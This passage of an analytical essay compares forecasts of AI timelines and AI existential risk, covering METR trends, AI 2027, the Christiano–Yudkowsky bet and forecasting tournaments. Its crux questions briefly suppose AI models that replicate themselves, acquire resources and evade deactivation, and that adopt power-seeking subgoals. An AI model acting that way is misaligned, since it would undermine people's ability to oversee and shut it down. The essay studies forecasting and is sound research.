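Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with some of this criticism. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, promised to correct a misleading graph, and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. They kept their main argument, that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also argued that a forecaster shouldn't leave out an important factor just because there is no data on it yet, and that their model was still the best available. Its revised versions had median dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, but still put the probability of their arrival by the end of 2027 at roughly 25–40%.

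*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a forecasting model must match past data. titotal wants a close match throughout. Lifland and Kokotajlo are willing to adjust a model by judgement, and they can fairly say that a plain exponential also relies on a judgement, that nothing will change. But the 45-month limit is a serious defect, because the model gives nearly the same answer for 15 minutes and 15 nanoseconds, so the measurement hardly affects the forecast. Lifland had never fully trusted the model's output. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and in August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

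Forecasters also have to choose where to stop the curve. titotal reports that Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a horizon of 10 years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months. They used the same data and the same model, but their thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which amounts to more than two years at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. In early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for the automated coder from 3 years to 1 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This may have been sensible, but it brought his forecast forward without any change in the trend.

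Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and expects the automated coder to arrive when uplift reaches 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 21 months, which gives May 2028 if we count from August 2026. But the current uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 in an internal survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. An uplift of 4 with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives mid-2027. An uplift of 1.04 with Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months gives spring 2030.

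Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because time horizons, uplift and revenue all led him to about the same date. But he chose the main parameters for all three, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three people had worked separately.

### Scenario and slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI also to take decades to transform the economy, with people remaining in control.

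*AI 2027* is the easier of the two to check. Lifland and colleagues estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. They consider its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate because it described China merging its AI projects into one national effort, which has not happened. Its largest quantitative error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

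The forecasters are grading their own work, though they report their misses. The bigger problem is that *AI 2027* had only one speed when it came out. Calling it on track at 75% speed means adding a speed parameter and setting it after seeing the results, and a fair comparison has to penalise that flexibility. Correct predictions from now on can count in favour of the slowed-down version, which puts the automated coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the right speed is 60%.

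*AI as Normal Technology* contains few dated predictions, so its record is hard to judge. METR's low estimate of uplift fits it well, because it shows how little a capable tool may speed up actual work. Commercial growth fits it less well. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the coding tool Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue had been growing tenfold each year. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that one company's sales can grow tenfold from a small base long before most of the economy changes. So neither the uplift estimate nor the revenue growth tests the paper's claim that the wider change will take decades.

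Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and several members of the AI Futures Project published a statement of what they agree on. Both sides expect AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, and both think it may keep failing at some mundane tasks. The AI Futures members accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it may not arrive this decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

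Given these concessions, most of the current evidence barely favors either side. If both sides expect benchmark scores to soar, then the Bayes factor between them for soaring scores is near 1, and the same is true for a rising time horizon. Because they agree about the near future, this is probably as close to a known tie as any broad dispute about AI will come. But the tie covers only the evidence they both expected, and they still disagree about whether strong AGI is near.

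### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the olympiad

An older dispute has the same structure. In late 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected rapid but continuous change, with the world economy doubling over four years before it doubled in one year. Yudkowsky thought an AI system might go from having minor economic effects to having overwhelming power, with little in between.

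Yudkowsky and Christiano each claimed that the same history supported his view. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which a modest change from the brains of other apes led to spaceflight. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, whereas companies work hard on every profitable improvement to AI, so they are unlikely to leave a large gain unexploited. He also cited the many technologies that had improved steadily. Yudkowsky thought those trends were easy to identify in hindsight but hard to use for prediction. Neither had written down beforehand what history should look like if he was right, so neither could show that it fitted his view better.

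Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on because they expected much the same from the next few years. They did find one disagreement, over whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's.

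With the probabilities at 8% and 16%, the Bayes factor is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone undecided between the two outlooks should move to 0.67 for Yudkowsky's, and someone who gave Christiano's a credence of 0.8 should lower it to 0.67. If there had been no gold, the factor would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Even a factor of 2 may overstate how much the result bears on takeoff, since each man based his number partly on what he knew about mathematics and AI. Christiano had also given less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved the sixth in 2025.

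### Which requirements hold?

None of these three disputes meets all six requirements for known equal fit.

| Requirement | Shapes of METR's trend | *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* | Christiano and Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same claim | Yes | Partly: one dates AGI, the other describes how technology spreads | Yes for the medal, loosely for takeoff |
| Same evidence, same exclusions | No: analysts differ over early models | Largely | Largely |
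| Predictions made in advance | No: fitted afterwards | Mainly *AI 2027* | Only for the medal |
| Flexibility penalised | Yes, in the reanalysis | No | Only for the medal |
| Agreed measure of fit | No | No | Only for the medal |
| Evidence from the disputed range | No | No | No |

The medal question is the best test of the rival models. Both men gave a probability for the same event, and the result favoured one of them, though only by a factor of 2. The broader disputes seem tied mostly because their participants haven't given probabilities for the same event, or because the event that would separate their views hasn't happened yet.

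It is already time to test METR's trends against each other. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the 89-day trend predicts a horizon of about 122 hours at the end of 2026, and the 196-day trend predicts about 22. The gap is far larger than the usual measurement error, but both figures are above 16 hours, where METR's suite stops being reliable. A suite with enough tasks of 100 hours or more, and measured human times for them, could show which trend is closer. It would be less useful for distinguishing exponential growth from the accelerating curves, which take longer to diverge, and it wouldn't show how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

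## Do rival views of AI risk have equal support?

People who agree that powerful AI is coming this century can still disagree widely about how dangerous it will be. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance of "powerful AI" by 2100, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains. But at the end of the study, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

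### The persuasion tournament

That study followed a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

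The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups were further apart on AI than on any other threat, and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for pandemics and nuclear war. A theory about AI can't explain that pattern, so part of the gap probably comes from a more general difference in outlook.

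Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion among the participants didn't materially move either side. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing weak evidence, and less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. But A and B are Bayesians, and sharing evidence that fits both of their models equally well doesn't bring them any closer. The better sign of bias is that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

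The format may also have been to blame. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Most of his teammates used anonymous usernames. Another participant often wished he could set up calls to examine people's assumptions. A third commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

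### A tie on 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Members of the public did far worse. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

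The experts and superforecasters tied overall, but there was a clear difference between them on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
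| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI.

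If the four AI results were independent, their Bayes factors would multiply to about 65, and someone who started undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress would end up with a credence of 0.98 in the experts' view. The results are far from independent, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, but they still favour the experts' view.

They don't favour the experts' view of extinction to the same degree, because they show how capable AI has become, not what it will do. In the later study, the two groups already agreed about powerful AI by 2100. If nearly all the risk comes from such AI, the worried group's 20% implies a chance of catastrophe of about 23% once it exists, and the sceptics' 0.12% implies about 0.13%. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Faster progress should still worry the sceptics who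 thought 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous.

The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy correlated with their views about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. For theories of catastrophe, the tournament therefore provides no estimate of r, the chance that someone with a given outlook favours the true model.

The tie in accuracy also does not show that the two groups' models of catastrophe fit the evidence equally well. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and a good score on nuclear weapons or carbon capture is weak evidence for or against anyone's theory of machine behaviour. The two groups also made similar forecasts on most near-term questions, so the answers could hardly favour either model. A commenter quotes the tournament report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the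 forecasters most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't provide a test for a long time either. Suppose one person puts the risk by 2100 at 20%, spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, and another puts it at 0.12%. If there has been no catastrophe by 2050, the Bayes factor in favour of the lower estimate will be only about 1.07.

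### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their follow-up partly to find out whether the tournament's participants had failed to converge because they didn't understand each other. The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

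Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. In the tournament, all of them had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The organisers expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. Because the organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart experts in general are.

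An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

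The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this change had causes other than persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument about the risk itself, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

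The groups understood each other's arguments. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked the sceptics and the worried group for the best arguments on each side, each group's list for the other side closely matched the other side's own. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But ignorance of the other side's case is no longer a plausible explanation for most of the gap.

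A better explanation is that the two groups started from opposite defaults. Sceptics thought that extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, while worried participants thought that survival would require a long series of things to go right. Both then applied the same sensible rule, that long chains of specific events are unlikely. Some invented figures show how much this can matter:

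- A sceptic thinks extinction requires four steps and gives each a 20% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.
- A worried colleague thinks survival requires three things to go right and gives each a 93% chance, again assuming the earlier ones have. The chance of survival is 0.93³, or about 80%, so the risk is about 20%.

None of the individual estimates looks extreme, and neither person needs any evidence that the other lacks. The groups also compared AI with different historical patterns. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive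 alongside something much cleverer than they are. That is largely a disagreement about priors, like the one between A and B.

### Looking for a question that would narrow the gap

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and their credence in catastrophe if the answer were yes. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each participant's credence would have to be after a no for their forecasts to be consistent.

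The most promising crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". For the answer to be yes, such a group has to conclude that models have all three abilities, so an alarming incident wouldn't be enough.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

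| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (worried) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A yes would widen the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to about 19. With a compromise probability of 22% for a yes, the expected gap is about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%, which would leave a gap of 21.5 points. So the best question that 22 people could find in eight weeks would narrow the gap by about one point on average.

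Most of that comes from Yael becoming less worried after a no, and she and Blake disagree about whether to expect the gap to narrow. By Blake's probabilities, the expected gap is 20.9 points, because he thinks a no is very likely and would lower Yael's credence. By Yael's, it stays at 22.7, because she can't expect her own credence to fall on average and Blake's would hardly move whatever happened. For any crux, a coherent person who expects the gap to narrow must expect the other person's credence to move.

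Arithmetic also partly explains why the effect is small. A sceptic whose credence is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will end up above 1%.

The participants disagreed about what the evidence would mean as well as how likely it was. After a yes on the METR question, the median sceptic would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, a Bayes factor of about 10. The median worried participant would stay at 25%. Some worried participants thought a yes would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would show that people were testing AI well enough to catch the danger. The groups were similarly split over whether the world economy growing by more than 15% in one year before 2070 would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference.

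These conditional forecasts may not be very stable. The organisers asked participants about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. When the organisers asked for about an hour's work on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below where the group had started.

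### The same questions as a test of the two outlooks

Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much the answer to each question would change the participants' views. Someone who hasn't taken a side can instead check which group gave the higher probability to what happened. For four of the questions, all with a 2030 deadline, the table gives the Bayes factor in favour of the group that each answer would support.

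| Question | Worried group | Sceptics | A yes favours the worried group by | A no favours the sceptics by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25 | 1.3 |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 8 | 4.5 |
| At least four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, of AI adopting subgoals that help with almost any goal | 65% | 14% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
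| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Some of these factors are much larger than 2, the factor by which the olympiad medal favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano. The last three questions were useless as cruxes, since their answers wouldn't have changed the median view in either group. But the question about testing is a good measure of the groups' foresight, because either answer would clearly favour one group over the other.

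An observer who gave each outlook a credence of 0.5 would have put the risk at about 12.5%, using the medians of 25% and 0.1% from the start of the study. If the answer to the METR question is yes, her credence in the worried outlook would rise to 0.96 and her estimate of the risk to about 24%. If the answer is no, they would fall to 0.43 and about 10%. She would learn far more from the answer than the participants expect to.

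This works only if forecasters who are right about AI in 2030 are more likely to be right about catastrophe by 2100, and the accuracy report found no such link in the tournament's early results. A superforecaster who misjudged how fast AI would pass a mathematics test may still be right that people will keep control of AI. The METR question is more relevant than the test scores because it is about AI acting against human control. But even a model that can evade deactivation may have no reason to kill anyone.

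### Closer forecasts over a thousand years

The two groups came much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. Besides extinction, the list included AI causing the population to fall by half, and average human well-being dropping below 4 on a ten-point scale because of AI. These are the median probabilities that at least one of the outcomes would happen in each period:

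| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The worried group therefore puts the risk over the whole thousand years at about 40%, and the sceptics put it at about 30%. The groups converge mostly because the list of outcomes is wider. Their credences in an existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of about 170, but their credences in any of the listed outcomes by that date differ by a factor of less than 5. Extending the period to a thousand years reduces that factor to 1.3.

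The two groups' similar totals partly reflect different fears. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, double the worried group's figure. The worried group thought AI was much more likely to cause extinction without anyone intending it than the sceptics did.

Timing is a large part of the remaining disagreement. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, though three of them said it would never happen. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy powerful AI widely. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study objects that the displacement question is hard to interpret because, for example, it doesn't specify whether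 humans count as displaced if they defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests.

So someone who says the two groups disagree by a factor of 170 and someone who says they nearly agree can both be right, because they are talking about different claims.

### One number from 20% and 0.12%

The choice of pooling rule hardly mattered for A and B, but it matters a great deal here. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives:

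√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017, a probability of about 1.7%

The average is almost exactly half the higher figure, and would be about 10% whether the sceptics' figure was 0.12% or zero. The geometric mean is very sensitive to how small the lower figure is. At the start of the study, one sceptic's forecast was one in a billion. Pooling that with 20% still gives an average of 10%, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.0016%.

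People may not be able to tell such tiny probabilities apart reliably. In a survey of the public for the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when respondents gave odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had views on the subject. But even if rewording the question lowered the sceptics' median only tenfold, the geometric result would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%.

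If exactly one of the two outlooks is right, using the ordinary average amounts to giving the worried outlook a credence of 0.5. Using the geometric average, 1.7%, amounts to giving it a credence of only 0.08. Anyone who uses either rule is in effect taking a position on how credible the worried outlook is.

Some decisions don't depend on which estimate of the risk is right. One sceptic thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high". But a precaution that removed the whole risk at 5% of the cost of the catastrophe would be worth buying if the chance of catastrophe were 10%, but not if it were 1.7%.

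### Deferring to others or trusting one's own model

The tournament offers some support for deference. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so adopting the group's view would usually have beaten keeping one's own. But averaging doesn't correct an error that everyone shares. On AI, the groups all gave the olympiad gold too low a probability, and averaging their forecasts would have given about 5.5%, which is worse than the experts' 8.6%.

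Anyone who wants to defer also has to decide whom to defer to. According to the tournament report, which another commenter quotes, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A different sample of experts might have given a different median forecast.

In the later study, each group was more willing to listen to people like itself. The question sceptics found most informative was whether superforecasters would come to give AI extinction at least a 5% chance. The worried group found it most informative to ask whether well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers would have ignored such a change entirely. One explained that the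 researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Judges reason similarly when they discount colleagues who hold a different theory of interpretation. Discounting the researchers for this reason violates Independence if the only evidence that they think badly is that they are worried about AI.

Both sides also had a more principled reason to rely on their own model. A worried participant argued that past cases are less useful here than in most forecasting, so one has to reason about AI directly. If that is right, a superforecaster's record on elections and oil prices is weak evidence about her judgement of AI risk. The sceptics argued that long chains of theoretical reasoning with no empirical check have often been wrong, so expertise in such reasoning isn't worth much either. Most evidence about judgemental forecasting comes from questions resolved within two years, and nobody has a record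 on catastrophes 77 years away.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they give each side reason to doubt itself as well as the other. This doubt affects a credence of 0.12% more than one of 20%. A sceptic who thinks there is a 10% chance that the worried outlook is right, and that the risk would then be 20%, should put the overall risk at 2% or more. To stay at 0.12%, she has to give that outlook less than a 0.6% chance. A worried participant can give the sceptics' outlook a 50% chance and still put the overall risk at 20%, as long as her own outlook implies a risk of about 40%.

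A sceptic would be right not to raise her credence in response to an alarming theory from someone with no claim to be her peer. But several of the worried participants had strong public records on short-run questions, and experts matched superforecasters in the tournament. It is hard to see what would justify being more than 99% sure that such people are wrong about a subject on which nobody has a record. This suggests that many of the sceptics should be well above 0.12%, though it doesn't show that they should move to 10%.

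### Applying the checklist

The dispute over AI risk meets the requirement that both sides judge the same claim better than the timelines debate does, because Rosenberg and colleagues gave everyone the same detailed definition of catastrophe. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the participants also had much the same evidence. But the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group gave little weight to base rates from ordinary technologies.

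Both groups made definite predictions about 2030, which is more than most participants in the timelines debate have done. Those predictions test the groups' expectations about the next few years, but only indirectly test their models of catastrophe. Neither group wrote down which outcomes its model of catastrophe allows, so nobody can yet penalise either model for flexibility. When people can read economic growth or a dangerous test result as either good or bad news, almost any outcome will fit either model.

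The remaining two requirements are clearly not met. The groups have no common measure of fit, since they disagree about how strongly a given result would bear on the chance of catastrophe, and sometimes about whether it would count for or against it. There is also no evidence from the disputed range, because nobody has yet seen how AI far more capable than people behaves.

The participants therefore don't know that their models fit the evidence equally well, and equal support would be even harder to establish. Their equal records on short-run questions don't establish equal fit or equal support.
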